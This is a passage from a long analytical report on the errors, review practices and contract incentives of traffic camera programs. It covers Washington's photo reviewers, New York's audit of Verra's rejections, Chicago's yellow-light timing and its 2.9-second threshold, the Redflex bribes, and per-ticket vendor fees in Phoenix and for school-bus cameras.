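The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Parking and Automated Traffic Enforcement Tickets* (2014) describes how the city reviewed a possible violation. An employee of the vendor or a contractor working for the police examined the images, decided whether they showed a violation and typed in the license plate. The system then searched registration databases for the owner. Another reviewer looked at the images and typed the plate again, and the software showed whether the two entries matched. A police officer gave final approval. Three or four people saw each case, while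 federal guidelines recommended two.

The police also had several checks on the reviewers. A contractor re-reviewed every rejection, partly to prevent reviewers from doing favors for friends, and the vendor ran a similar check. Unlike New Orleans, Washington checked approvals too. A contractor spot-checked tickets almost daily, and a manager automatically received one ticket from every batch of up to 400. At the program's volume, this would be more than 1,600 tickets a year, enough for a useful estimate of the error rate if the manager kept a tally. The inspector general published no results from these checks.

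But all of these people were looking at the same pictures, which often did not show clearly which car had been speeding. Most of Washington's speed cameras did not record which lane the car measured by the radar was in. When a photograph showed two or more vehicles going the same way, reviewers had to decide whether they could safely blame one of them.

The rule for doing this had changed several times. One reviewer recalled that reviewers were once told to reject any image with a second vehicle in it, and later only those in which the second vehicle's plate was visible. By the time of the evaluation, the vehicles had to be "a decent amount of distance" apart, in the reviewer's words, but the written rules gave no way to measure this. A supervisor said that the speeding car was "usually the closer one". Someone else described asking whether a member of the public who got the ticket would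 contest it, a rule of thumb that had little to do with the evidence.

Until August 2013, the city's regulations set out a precise method for identifying the vehicle the radar had measured. A hearing examiner placed a transparent overlay with two diagonal lines on the photograph, and the vehicle between the lines was the one measured. The city then replaced this provision with a sentence requiring only that the images make it possible to identify the vehicle.

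An example in the police training manual shows how hard these cases can be. Two photographs show a school bus and a recorded speed of 61 miles per hour. The manual correctly tells reviewers to reject the case, and explains that the radar had probably measured a car hidden to the left of the bus. The inspector general noticed that neither the bus nor two other vehicles had moved between the photographs, so a car doing 61 in the same traffic was unlikely, and a faulty reading was at least as plausible. The manual's explanation was apparently mistaken, and a reviewer who learned from it might not recognize the next false reading.

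Reviewers said they handled 100 to 200 cases an hour, or one every 18 to 36 seconds. One said 500 an hour was possible, or about one every seven seconds.

They also disagreed about what to do when the car in the picture did not match the registration record. If the camera photographs a pickup truck and the plate belongs to a sedan, someone may have misread the plate, or the driver may have put another car's plate on the truck. Two reviewers said they always rejected such cases. A manager said a ticket could go out if the plate was clear. Neighboring Arlington County and Prince George's County did not issue tickets in such cases. The inspector general's office reported frequent letters from out-of-state motorists who insisted that the car in the picture was not theirs, though it did not say how many.

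The police department rejected the recommendation to drop every case with more than one vehicle traveling in the same direction, saying this would make enforcement nearly impossible in a busy city. It was installing new cameras that mark the speeding car in the image, and said it used the older ones on roads with a single lane in each direction. The inspector general answered that reviewers would still have to reject some of the new cameras' images because the vehicles were too close together. The department made a partial concession on mismatched registrations, promising that a second reviewer would look for the reason and that staff would dismiss the case if they found none.

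This evaluation cannot show how many wrong tickets Washington issued. The inspector general's staff observed the review and conducted about 50 interviews for a wider study of the city's ticketing, but they did not check a sample of camera tickets. They assumed that most were accurate, "not having tested the assumption". The interviews do show that reviewers were inconsistent. If one reviewer approves a mismatched registration and another rejects it, at least one of them is wrong, even if an auditor cannot tell which.

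### New York: speeding cases thrown away

Auditors for the New York City Comptroller looked for the opposite mistake, violations that Verra had wrongly rejected. City technicians never saw the events that Verra rejected. The auditors selected 195 of the 424,528 events rejected between November 15 and December 31, 2022, and reviewed the video of each.

The auditors judged 12 of the rejections (6%) to be wrong. Verra had rejected five events involving garbage trucks by applying a rule meant for bus-lane cameras, and had wrongly recorded four others as showing no vehicle. It had rejected another event for falling outside the cameras' operating hours, although the cameras had been running around the clock since August. The auditors could not verify a further 11 rejections because Verra had no records to prove its claim that it had received the owner's details too late from the motor vehicle department.

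The New York City Comptroller's *Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024), a short summary of the audit, reports errors in almost 12% of the sampled events. That figure combines the 12 wrong rejections with the 11 unverified ones. The auditors also estimated that the city lost about $865,500 in fines over the six weeks, equivalent to some 17,300 tickets. This estimate indicates only the possible scale of the problem, because the auditors said their sample results could not be projected to all rejections.

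Some cameras had results unusual enough to notice without looking at the images. In December 2022, one in Queens recorded 702 events that led to only 13 tickets, and one in Brooklyn had 950 of its 1,031 events rejected. Most of these rejections were labeled "No Vehicle Present", and Verra admitted that it had been using this label incorrectly. The city could have noticed the problem from a table of rejections by camera, but its contract did not give it the right to the underlying data by location.

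Verra earned a monthly fee for each active camera, so it lost no revenue when its staff rejected a valid case. A flat fee removes the vendor's incentive to approve bad tickets but gives it no incentive to avoid wrongful rejections. Those rejections hurt road safety, because a speeding driver who never gets a ticket has less reason to slow down.

Whether a rejection counts as a mistake also depends partly on the definition. Verra had rejected some of the "No Vehicle Present" events because its staff could not tell which lane the speeding car was in, and New York's auditors counted this as an error. Washington's inspector general, however, wanted reviewers to be similarly cautious whenever a picture contained more than one moving vehicle. An agency that wants fewer wrong tickets from ambiguous pictures has to accept that more speeding drivers will avoid tickets, and it should make that choice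 openly in its rules instead of leaving it to individual reviewers.

The summary also states that the city "accurately issued tickets to drivers", but the evidence for this is weaker than for the findings on rejections. The auditors examined the city's procedures and the calibration certificates of 50 cameras, but their account of their methods does not mention rechecking a sample of issued tickets.

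The New York City Department of Transportation agreed to all eight recommendations, including full access to rejected images and regular checks of a sample. It objected to being blamed for lost revenue, saying the program exists to deter speeding. In March 2023, the department had already said its next contract would require the ability to audit rejections. It sought bids in 2024, according to Streetsblog NYC's *DOT Seeks New Camera Enforcement Contractor to Better Catch Obscured License Plates* (2024). It chose Verra again in March 2025, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams, DOT Commissioner Rodriguez Prepare for Expansion of Red-Light Cameras* (2025).

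Missing and unreadable plates, the largest source of rejections, have received more public attention. The New York City Comptroller credits the audit with prompting a joint city and state task force against drivers who hide or fake their plates. Streetsblog NYC's *DOT Re-Ups With Speed Camera Operator But Temp Tags Are Still Unticketable* (2026) explains that cars with temporary plates still go unticketed because other states do not give the city access to the registration records. Better reviewers could not fix this, because they would still lack those records.

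### Estimating the catch rate

To estimate a catch rate, an auditor has to examine both what the reviewers rejected and what they approved. Let R be the number of rejections and g the share of them that were justified. Let A be the number of approvals and w the share of them that were wrong. The reviewers caught R·g wrong items and missed A·w, so

catch rate = R·g ÷ (R·g + A·w).

Suppose reviewers approve 300,000 tickets and reject 20,000 candidate violations. An auditor draws 500 from each group at random and finds that 450 of the rejections were justified and 10 of the approvals were wrong. The reviewers caught about 18,000 wrong items (90% of 20,000) and missed about 6,000 (2% of 300,000), for a catch rate of 75%.

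New York's auditors sampled only rejections, so they had an indication of g but none of w. In Baltimore, the consultants at URS sampled only approvals. Neither audit could produce a catch rate, because that requires samples of both. URS's audit is more useful to the public because it gives the number of people who received a ticket they should not have.

The formula does not include review times. A very short time can show that a reviewer had no chance to examine the evidence, which makes a high catch rate implausible for any error that takes longer to see, but a long time does not show that the reviewer is good. Collecting review times takes no extra work, because the software already records them for every ticket and every officer. An agency could use them to choose which approvals to recheck, starting with those that took three seconds, as long as it also rechecks a random sample to estimate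 the overall error rate.

Sample size matters most for approvals, because there are so many that a small change in w means thousands of tickets. If 10 tickets in a sample of 500 are wrong, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 3.6%, so the catch rate in the example could be between 62% and 86%. New Orleans rechecks 100 tickets in a year. If 2 of those were wrong, the catch rate could be anywhere from 46% to 96%.

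The person who rechecks also needs better evidence than the original reviewer had. A New Orleans supervisor who rechecks a school-zone photograph will approve it again, because the error is not in the photograph. The supervisor needs the school's calendar to find it. In Washington, a supervisor rechecking a photograph of two cars would need a record of which lane the radar had measured.

Planting known errors in the queue avoids part of this difficulty, since the auditor already knows the right answer. If reviewers reject 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of error is 75%. The test doesn't measure how well they catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, so an agency would still need the random sample. Neither method takes much staff time. At two minutes each, rechecking 500 approvals and 500 rejections takes about 33 hours, less than one employee's working week.

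## Chicago and the length of yellow lights

A red-light camera's pictures usually show clearly that a car crossed the stop line after the signal turned red, but not whether the driver had a fair chance to stop. That depends on how long the signal stays yellow (the yellow interval), which someone at the city chose in advance.

Chicago argued about its yellow lights in public in 2014, when it had the largest red-light camera program in the country. The city switched on its first cameras in November 2003 and had 384 by 2011. By September 2014 it had issued 5.0 million tickets, which brought in more than $520 million, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014).

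### How engineers set the yellow

A driver who sees the light turn yellow can brake or carry on. The yellow should last long enough that anyone too close to stop comfortably can still reach the intersection before the red. The Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional association, recommends this formula:

y = t + v ÷ (2a + 2Gg)

- y is the yellow interval in seconds.
- t is the time a driver takes to notice the light and react, usually 1 second.
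- v is the speed of approaching cars, in feet per second.
- a is a comfortable rate of braking, usually 10 feet per second squared.
- G is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared.
- g is the slope of the road as a fraction, positive uphill and negative downhill. Cars stop sooner uphill, so the yellow can be shorter.

The formula follows from the stopping distance. On level ground a car travels v·t feet before the driver brakes and another v²/(2a) feet while braking. A driver closer to the intersection than that has to keep going, and covering the full stopping distance at a steady speed takes t + v/(2a) seconds.

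At 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, the result is 1 + 44/20 = 3.2 seconds. At 35 it is about 3.6. Engineers prefer to use the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below, and where nobody has measured it they commonly add 7 miles per hour to the speed limit, as WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* explains. Chicago doesn't use the formula. It has one yellow for streets with a limit of 30 or lower and another for faster ones:

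| Speed limit | Formula, at the limit | Formula, 7 mph over the limit | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 3.2 s | 3.7 s | 3.0 s |
| 35 mph | 3.6 s | 4.1 s | 4.0 s |

Chicago's four-second yellow is about right at 35 miles per hour. The dispute is about the 30 mph streets, where a three-second yellow would suit a car going about 27 mph.

A car traveling at 30 mph needs 141 feet to stop comfortably and covers 132 feet during a three-second yellow. A driver between 132 and 141 feet from the stop line when the light turns yellow must either brake a little harder than is comfortable or enter on red. At 37 mph, this stretch of road grows from 9 feet to 39.

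The cameras also allow some leeway, compiling evidence only if the signal has been red for at least 0.3 seconds when the car enters, according to the Chicago Department of Transportation's *Automated Red-Light Camera Enforcement Violation Processing Methods & Criteria* (2018). The worst-placed driver at 30 miles per hour enters 0.2 seconds after the light turns red and gets no ticket, but at 37 miles per hour that gap grows to 0.7 seconds and the driver gets one. So the missing fraction of a second of yellow mostly affects people who drive slightly over the limit or take longer than a second to react.

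City officials thought it was wrong to time yellow lights for speeding drivers. David Zavattero, who oversaw the red-light cameras, objected to timing signals for cars going 40 miles per hour, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *Yellow Journalism* (2014). The article, which defends the city, also notes that the federal manual on traffic signals has recommended a minimum of three seconds since 1935. However, the manual gives a range of three to six seconds, so the minimum is not a recommendation to use three seconds on every street.

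Cross traffic was reasonably well protected. After the yellow, signals show red in every direction for a moment so that late cars can clear the intersection. At one crossing on Peterson Avenue, WBEZ timed a yellow of three seconds and an all-red period that alternated between one and two. The engineers' formulas called for 3.7 seconds of yellow and about half a second of all-red. The totals are similar, 4 to 5 seconds against 4.2, but less of Chicago's total was yellow. Davey Warren, an engineer who had spent most of a career at the Federal Highway Administration, told WBEZ that this was probably safe but was "basically entrapping drivers into running red lights".

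### What a longer yellow changes

Warren said that lengthening a yellow by one second would reduce violations by 50% to 60% and crashes by 35% to 40%. WBEZ doesn't name the studies behind these figures. Streetsblog Chicago also accepted that several studies had found fewer crashes after cities lengthened their yellows. Chicago would see a smaller effect if it only followed the formula, which would add 0.2 to 0.7 seconds on the city's 30 mph streets.

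The city's transportation department expects no lasting benefit from longer yellow lights. It argues that drivers would soon learn about the extra time and treat it as part of the green, and that reckless drivers would keep running reds. This is a reason to continue a before-and-after study for many months, until drivers are used to the new timing.

Some of the drop in violations also occurs without any change in driving, because a driver who used to enter half a second into the red now enters legally on yellow. Fewer crashes are better evidence of a safety benefit, though a study has to check whether the all-red period changed too.

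Cities time yellow lights in different ways. In a 2012 survey of more than 200 transportation agencies in the United States, Canada and Germany, almost 40% used the ITE formula and only 6% used Chicago's method. The ITE's 2017 survey gave similar numbers, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Drivers may have cause to complain about yellow-light timing* (2019).

### Short lights and low thresholds

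People who complain about yellow lights at camera sites may mean any of three practices. A city can shorten a yellow light, which gives drivers less warning. It can leave a yellow light shorter than the engineering standard, as it may have been for decades. Or it can lower the enforcement threshold, which here means the shortest recorded yellow after which it will issue a ticket, without changing the signal's timing.

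Florida's is the closest case to officials shortening yellow lights. State officials quietly approved shorter yellows at camera intersections, which raised the number of tickets, and reversed course in 2013 after a public outcry, according to *Red Light Cameras Tag Thousands for Undeserved Tickets*, a Chicago Tribune investigation reprinted by Government Technology. WBEZ adds that the timing of Florida's lights had not followed the engineering formulas and that the state's transportation department ordered the yellows lengthened.

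In Maryland, yellow lights had stayed short. A 2004 law raised the minimum to 3.5 seconds after complaints that drivers were being ambushed. Frank Murphy of Baltimore's transportation department said the lights had always been three seconds.

Lynwood, a suburb of Chicago, has a camera at an intersection where the yellow arrow for right turns lasts just over three seconds and the other yellows about four. A driver's wife contested a $100 ticket issued there, arguing that the arrow was too short, and lost. The deputy police chief told ABC7 Chicago that the state controls the timing and that nobody had changed it since before the camera was installed. The arrow may also meet the standard for yellow lights, because cars usually slow down before a turn and need less time to stop.

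Chicago keeps its yellow lights shorter than the standard on 30 mph streets, but a lower enforcement threshold caused the 2014 scandal. Many headline writers confused the two. ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets* describes the threshold correctly in its first sentence, but its full headline attributes the tickets to shorter yellow lights.

### Tickets at 2.9 seconds

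Redflex Traffic Systems, Chicago's vendor from 2003, had at the city's request rejected every event with a recorded yellow below three seconds. Xerox, which had run Baltimore's speed cameras until the end of 2012, took over in February 2014. Chicago told Xerox to accept yellows of 2.9 seconds and above, and didn't announce the change.

It based the new threshold on an industry standard for traffic signals, which allows any interval to differ from its setting by up to a tenth of a second. Small variations in the power supply can cause these differences, so a light set to 3.0 seconds may show yellow for 2.97 seconds in one cycle and 3.02 in the next.

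Xerox's software made these differences look larger because it cut off the digits after the first decimal place instead of rounding. A yellow of 3.09 seconds appears on the ticket as 3.0, and one of 2.999 appears as 2.9, so a light a thousandth of a second short looks a tenth short. If the true times varied evenly around three seconds, about half would appear as 2.9. With ordinary rounding, everything from 2.95 up to 3.05 would have appeared as 3.0.

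The change added about 77,000 tickets at $100 each, or $7.7 million in fines. Robert Sussman, an administrative law judge who heard drivers' appeals, raised the problem publicly that August. Barnet Fagel, a video specialist who helps drivers contest tickets, had brought five cases before Sussman, and the city sent three attorneys and several officials to what would normally have been a short hearing without lawyers. Two of the five cases were red-light tickets, and Sussman dismissed both. He then said that 60% to 70% of tickets were "coming up under three seconds" since Xerox had taken over, and promised to keep dismissing them, according to The Expired Meter and DNAinfo Chicago's *Chicago, Illinois: Judge Throws Out Camera Tickets Over Short Yellows*.

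Fagel said the short yellow times went back at least six years. That is consistent with the city's insistence that it had not changed the lights, because the same variations would have occurred under Redflex, which threw those events out.

On September 22, 2014, the transportation department told Xerox to stop processing events with a yellow light shorter than 3.0 seconds. It made this instruction permanent in October, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety* (2014).

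### Was the change unfair?

Inspector General Joseph Ferguson saw no evidence that the city had intended "to do anything nefarious or unfair". In an interview quoted in Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin*, he said the lights had stayed the same and nearly all of the 77,000 drivers had still broken the law.

The cameras' grace period supports this. By 2018, they ticketed only drivers who entered the intersection at least 0.3 seconds after the light turned red. If the same rule applied in 2014, anyone ticketed after a 2.9-second yellow entered at least 3.2 seconds after the light turned yellow, and would have run the red even with a full three-second yellow.

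The Tribune mainly criticized the city's conduct. The paper wrote that Mayor Rahm Emanuel's back-and-forth policy cast further doubt on the fairness of a program that had already had a bribery scandal. A driver who entered on red after a yellow of 2.95 seconds would have received no ticket under Redflex and a $100 fine under Xerox, and had no way of knowing that the rule had changed. Ferguson also warned in a written review that unannounced changes appear unfair, and advised the city either to return to 3.0 seconds or to publish the lower threshold.

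The critics seem to be right about the secrecy but wrong if they mean that the city trapped innocent drivers. Ferguson's defense doesn't settle whether three seconds is long enough. A driver who enters the intersection 0.5 seconds into the red after a three-second yellow has broken the law, but would have entered legally if the yellow had lasted 3.7 seconds.

### Why the reviewers approved them

Two people reviewed every candidate violation, one at the vendor and one at IBM, which held a separate contract with the city's finance department. They could see two photographs of the car, a picture of its plate and a 12-second video. They also had the recorded speed, the speed limit, the length of the yellow and the time since the light had turned red.

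Chicago's reviewers had more evidence than Baltimore's, including the length of the yellow light, but their job was to compare that length with rules the city had agreed with the vendor. Once the city lowered the threshold to 2.9 seconds, a reviewer who approved a ticket with a 2.9-second yellow was doing the job correctly. Even perfect reviewers with unlimited time would have approved all 77,000 tickets, because checking an image against a threshold cannot reveal that the threshold is wrong. They also would not have objected to three-second yellows on streets where the formula gives 3.7.

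The contract's quality test had the same limitation. Redflex owed damages if fewer than 85% of the events its staff accepted were good enough for a ticket, and under Xerox the threshold was 90%. The second reviewer applied the same rules as the first, so the test could catch carelessness but not a mistake in the rules.

Sussman and some other hearing officers could question the threshold because they worked independently of the transportation department and applied the law as they understood it. The city's lawyers responded by arranging to train the hearing officers on yellow-light times, but had not scheduled the training by October, when the city restored the old threshold.

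### The ticket spikes

The Tribune had already reported a different problem in July 2014. After a ten-month investigation of more than four million tickets, it found that some cameras had suddenly issued many times their usual number and then gone back to normal. It counted more than 13,000 questionable tickets at the 12 intersections with the most striking spikes. City officials learned of the spikes from the reporters.

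At Ashland Avenue and Madison Street, a camera that had averaged 1.3 tickets a day issued about 56 a day for 17 days in 2013. Officials first suggested an event at a nearby arena, but the Tribune found none that could explain the increase. The inspector general ruled out heavier traffic as a general cause, because violations per thousand vehicles had also risen, and found no sign that anyone had shortened the yellow lights at these sites. By October the city had a likely cause for only three of the 12 intersections.

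At 119th and Halsted streets, a configuration error caused a spike in tickets. Redflex's cameras used wire loops under the pavement to measure each approaching car's speed, and recorded only cars going fast enough to seem likely to run the light. The minimum was supposed to be 15 miles per hour, but from late April to June 2011 it was apparently 5 at this intersection, so the camera recorded cars creeping toward a right turn. The city issued 1,717 tickets there in 52 days, or about 33 a day, up from fewer than three. The inspector general attributed 1,618 of them to the low setting.

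The setting alone could not make a ticket wrong, because a right turn on red is legal after a full stop and the video should have shown whether the car had stopped. Drivers appealed 242 of these tickets and won 109 of the appeals (45%), almost always because the hearing officer found that the car had stopped. Both reviewers had approved all 109 of those tickets. Joseph Schofer, an engineering professor at Northwestern University, wondered whether anyone had watched the videos.

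The share of wrong tickets at this camera is between 6%, if only the 109 were wrong, and 45%, if drivers who never appealed had cases as good as those who did. Some hearing officers may also have been lenient. When the Tribune watched videos of dismissed tickets from another intersection, it saw cars that had slowed to a crawl but not stopped.

Under ordinary settings, the camera filtered out most slow cars before human review. With the lower setting, reviewers had to judge far more near-stops, which are harder to assess than a car driving straight through a red light. A technician whose checklist included the trigger speed visited the site on May 17, 2011, in the middle of the spike, and noted no problem with that setting. In July 2014, Zavattero was still telling the Tribune that no trigger speeds had changed.

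The spikes at a second intersection, where Kimball, Lincoln and McCormick avenues meet, turned out to be the only times the camera worked properly. The detector in the right-turn lane was broken for most of four and a half years, and the number of tickets jumped whenever it briefly came back to life. The inspector general estimated that the city had missed as many as 45,444 violations:

(32 − 4 violations a day) × 1,623 days = 45,444.

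The Tribune had also noticed that the recorded length of yellow lights there varied between three and four seconds during a spike in tickets. The city explained that the right-turn arrow had a three-second yellow and the main signal a four-second one. Ferguson's office accepted this explanation, and almost all the tickets in that spike were for right turns.

Two tickets from this camera showed a yellow light of 0.05 seconds. The pictures suggest the light had been red for a long time, so the drivers may well have been guilty. But Redflex was supposed to reject any ticket with a yellow under three seconds, and a reviewer who read the number would have known something was wrong with the measurement.

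The third explained spike lasted two days in August 2012, at Halsted, Fullerton and Lincoln. Someone had damaged a signal pole, and drivers could no longer see the lights mounted on it. On August 3 the camera recorded 33 violations before the repair and one afterwards. The signal that appeared most clearly in the video still worked. The damaged one was farther away and harder to see, so a reviewer might not have realized that drivers had less warning than usual.

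The other nine spikes may never be explained, because Redflex had kept some maintenance records on computers at the intersections, and Xerox erased the hard drives to reuse the machines. For the same reason, the inspector general could not entirely rule out deliberate tampering, though the surviving records contained no evidence of it.

Someone could have caught the spikes as they happened by counting tickets. Redflex's contract required the company to check each camera's data for anomalies every day, but didn't define an anomaly. City staff looked once a month at the ten cameras with the most tickets and the ten with the fewest, mainly to find broken ones. They told the inspector general that their job had been to keep the cameras running rather than to make sure they were accurate.

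After the scandal, the city and Xerox built a system that sends an alert when a camera's count differs sharply from its average over the previous 60 days. It would probably have caught the spike at 119th and Halsted within days. It would not flag a detector that had been broken for years, because its 60-day average would also be low.

### Two very different error rates

The city offered drivers ticketed during the spikes another review and hired Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, to carry it out. Sudo (2014), in *Audit Upholds Majority Of Red-Light Camera Tickets*, reported that the firm had found 126 invalid tickets out of 15,885, less than 1%. Sudo also wrote that Sussman had dismissed 60% to 70% of contested tickets.

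The figure of less than 1% is wrongly based on all of the roughly 15,900 eligible tickets. Drivers had to ask for the review, and Grant Thornton examined only 3,268 tickets. It confirmed 95.8% of those, according to the Chicago Department of Transportation's *2014 Annual Report City of Chicago Automated Enforcement Program* (2015). So about 4% of the tickets it checked, or roughly 137, were invalid. The earlier count of 126 may predate the last reviews.

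Even 4% is hard to apply to all the spike tickets. Drivers who believed they were innocent had more reason to ask for a review, which would raise the rate, but hearing officers had already dismissed some of the worst tickets years before, which would lower it. The city had also checked a random sample of 300 videos from the spikes and reported no errors, though a 4% error rate should have produced about 12. The city refused to release the videos, so outsiders could not tell whether its staff had been less strict than Grant Thornton or the drivers who asked for a review had better cases.

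Grant Thornton checked whether the pictures on old Redflex tickets showed a violation. Sussman's figure comes from hearing appeals against new Xerox tickets and checking whether the recorded yellow had lasted three seconds. These are different tests, so a ticket could pass one and fail the other.

Selection can account for much of the remaining difference. In 2013 the city issued 572,270 tickets. At that pace it would have issued about 330,000 in the seven months of the lower threshold, and the 77,000 with short yellows would be a little under a quarter of them. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 tickets show a yellow of 2.9 seconds, and that 20% of the drivers who get them notice this and appeal, while only 4% of other drivers appeal. The hearing officers would then receive 50 cases with a short yellow and 30 without, so 62.5% of their cases would have a short yellow, compared with 25% of all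 tickets.

The appeal rates in this example are invented, but overall rates in Chicago were similarly low. From 2007 to 2013, drivers contested 4.6% of red-light tickets, and hearing officers dismissed 9.6% of the contested ones. Sussman's dismissal rate was far above that average because the threshold was new and not every hearing officer treated a reading of 2.9 as a reason to dismiss.

### The Redflex bribes

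While Redflex ran the cameras, it was bribing the city official who managed the program. John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, sat on the committee that recommended the company in 2003 and helped it win more business until 2011. In return he received cash, meals, golf trips and hotel rooms, according to *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption* (U.S. Attorney's Office). Much of the money went through a friend, Martin O'Malley, whom Redflex hired as a contractor. O'Malley testified that he often handed Bills envelopes of cash in restaurants.

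A jury convicted Bills on all 20 counts in January 2016, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay about $2 million in restitution. Karen Finley, Redflex's former chief executive, pleaded guilty and received 30 months, and O'Malley received six months, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*. In 2013, the city had already barred Redflex from bidding again. In 2017, the company agreed to pay $20 million to settle the city's fraud suit, according to the Chicago Mayor's Press Office's *Mayor Emanuel Announces $20 Million Settlement Between City Of Chicago And Redflex* (2017).

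Under its contract, Redflex earned a fixed monthly fee for each camera, whatever the number of tickets. A spike in tickets brought it no extra income, so the contract gives little reason to connect the bribes with the spikes. The company gained from having more cameras, and O'Malley's pay rose each time the city added one. Over ten years the city paid Redflex $126 million.

The bribes may therefore have affected how many cameras Chicago had more than how it judged the pictures. In 2013 the inspector general could not confirm the city's claim that it had placed cameras where crashes were frequent. Texas A&M researchers hired by the Tribune later studied 90 cameras and found that 43 were at intersections that had averaged fewer than four crashes a year (Sudo, 2014, *Study Shows Red Light Cameras, Shorter Yellow Light Times May Cancel Out*). One of the researchers questioned whether cameras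 at such places made anyone safer.

Corruption also weakened supervision. The person best placed to demand Redflex's daily reports was taking bribes from the company, and the transportation department had no record that anyone had ever requested them.

### Since 2014

The rules the city published in 2018 require a measured yellow of at least 3.0 seconds where the signal is set to three, and 4.0 where it is set to four. The software still cuts off the extra digits, but this no longer affects drivers because any yellow below three seconds rules out a ticket. The city gives up some valid cases this way, but it avoids arguments at hearings about hundredths of a second.

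ABC7 Chicago (2019) timed the lights at three camera intersections and found that drivers had less time to get through in the directions the cameras monitored, because the green lights were shorter. A shorter green means more waiting and perhaps more temptation to hurry, but it doesn't reduce the warning drivers get before the red.

Chicago has kept its yellow lights at three and four seconds. In 2012 the Federal Highway Administration amended its manual to require agencies to use engineering practices to time yellow lights by June 2017. The Chicago Department of Transportation says that engineering judgment supports its timings, and that it changed none of them before or after installing the cameras. It also says they follow the recommendations of the Institute of Transportation Engineers, but the institute's formula gives at least 3.2 seconds for a level street with a 30 mph limit.

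## Contracts that pay vendors by the ticket

A vendor's contract determines whether it loses money when its staff reject a candidate violation. Baltimore's vendors lost a fee with each rejection, while Redflex, which earned a flat fee in Chicago, did not.

Vendors usually offer cities three kinds of contract, according to the City of Phoenix's *City Council Policy Session Agenda* (2024). In a revenue-share contract, the city pays nothing for the cameras and splits the fines with the vendor. In a subscription, the city pays a flat fee and keeps the fines. A hybrid contract combines a lower flat fee with a payment for each ticket, typically $20 to $45 in the Phoenix area. City staff recommended the hybrid because it seemed to be the most widely used.

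### Phoenix: $20 for each paid ticket

Phoenix first used cameras from 2001 to the end of 2019. Under the last contract of that period, the city paid the vendor $31.85 for each ticket that had gone through the court. In fiscal year 2018–19 the program took in about $1.3 million. After paying the vendor and the equivalent of five and a half employees, the city kept about $57,000. Its five-year average was $28,000 a year.

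The Associated Press (2019) cited council briefing material that put net income at more than $7 million for the nine years to September 2018, or over $770,000 a year. The two sets of figures cover different periods and may not deduct the same costs. A city that keeps $770,000 a year has plenty of reason to want more tickets, but it would have little if it kept only $28,000.

Phoenix's cameras came back in February 2026, with Verra Mobility as the vendor. All 17 enforce speed limits, and the city began issuing citations on March 25, according to the City of Phoenix's *Photo Safety* page. Staff had proposed building on a contract that neighboring Scottsdale had already awarded, without holding a competition. They asked the council to authorize spending of up to $12 million, the City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows.

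Verra receives $3,000 a month for each camera and $20 for each paid ticket, according to Phoenix New Times' *What to do if you get caught*, which quotes the contract. The fixed fees come to $612,000 a year. Ticket fees would match that at 30,600 paid tickets a year, or about five per camera per day.

During the 30-day warning period, nine of the cameras recorded 70,000 speeding violations, about 260 per camera per day. If violations at those nine cameras fell by 80% once fines began, and drivers paid only one ticket in five, Verra would still earn about $670,000 a year from tickets, more than from its fixed fees.

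The contract also makes Verra responsible for finding drivers and serving their tickets in person. In Arizona, a driver can ignore a mailed camera ticket until it is served this way, and the city drops the ticket if nobody serves it in time. Verra's process servers must try at least three times, and may then search a paid database for another address. Verra gets its $20 only if the driver pays, so it has a reason to keep looking.

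A vendor that is paid only when a driver pays the ticket, rather than for every ticket issued, has some reason to avoid obvious mistakes, since it earns nothing when a driver contests a ticket and wins. But it earns the full $20 when an innocent driver pays just to be done with it. Ryan Cummings, a lawyer whose firm publishes a guide to these tickets, told Phoenix New Times that "a lot of people just pay it".

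A vendor that forwards more doubtful cases also leaves the police less time to check each one. In its 2024 report, the City of Phoenix estimated that one police employee could review the citations from up to six cameras, so 17 cameras would need about three people. If those three had reviewed all 70,000 events from the warning period, working full time, they would have had about 26 seconds for each. In practice they may have more time, because Verra can screen out some events first and drivers may slow down.

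Per-ticket fees can be much lower than $20. In 2026, Northglenn, a suburb of Denver, considered a contract with Verra at $1,500 a month per camera plus about $7 per citation (City of Northglenn, *CR 61 Verra Mobility Speed Enforcement Agreement*, 2026). The $7 covers issuing and mailing the citation, collecting the fine and managing the court paperwork. The company's incentive to issue more tickets depends on its profit per ticket, which is smaller than the fee. If the work costs it nearly $7, it gains almost nothing from an extra ticket.

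### School buses and a share of the fine

Percentage contracts can make a single ticket worth far more to the vendor. BusPatrol, the best-known company in this business, equips school buses with cameras that use AI to detect drivers who pass while the bus's stop sign is out. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the police review the footage and the driver receives a $250 ticket, according to *The AI School Bus Camera Company Blanketing America in Tickets* (Duncan, 2026). BusPatrol tells cities that the technology costs them nothing.

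Under BusPatrol's contract with Suffolk County, New York, drivers covered the cost through their fines, and the company received 45% of the revenue. Its share of a $250 fine was $112.50, more than five times what Verra earns from a paid ticket in Phoenix.

Duncan reports that one spot in Montgomery County, outside an apartment building on a six-lane road in Silver Spring, produced more than 11,500 tickets in a decade. At $250 each, they would be worth about $2.9 million. So many tickets in one place may mean that drivers there are reckless, or that many don't realize traffic in all the lanes has to stop. If the problem is confusion, better signs or a bus stop on a quieter street might protect the children more than another thousand tickets would, but a vendor paid a share of the fines would lose income.

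Florida has had trouble with both school-bus cameras and school-zone speed cameras. The Miami-Dade sheriff suspended the county's BusPatrol program in 2025 after complaints about wrongly issued tickets. LaGrone (2026) reports in *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* that drivers' lawsuits elsewhere in the state were mostly dismissed or delayed, while citations numbered in the millions.

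In November 2026 a judge refused to dismiss one of these cases, a suit over how Hillsborough County handles appeals against school-bus tickets, and the driver who brought it now wants to represent a class (LaGrone, 2026, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*). Appeals also affect the vendor's incentives, because a company that earns a share of each fine has less to lose from a mistaken ticket if drivers find it hard to get the ticket overturned.

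### Cost-neutral contracts

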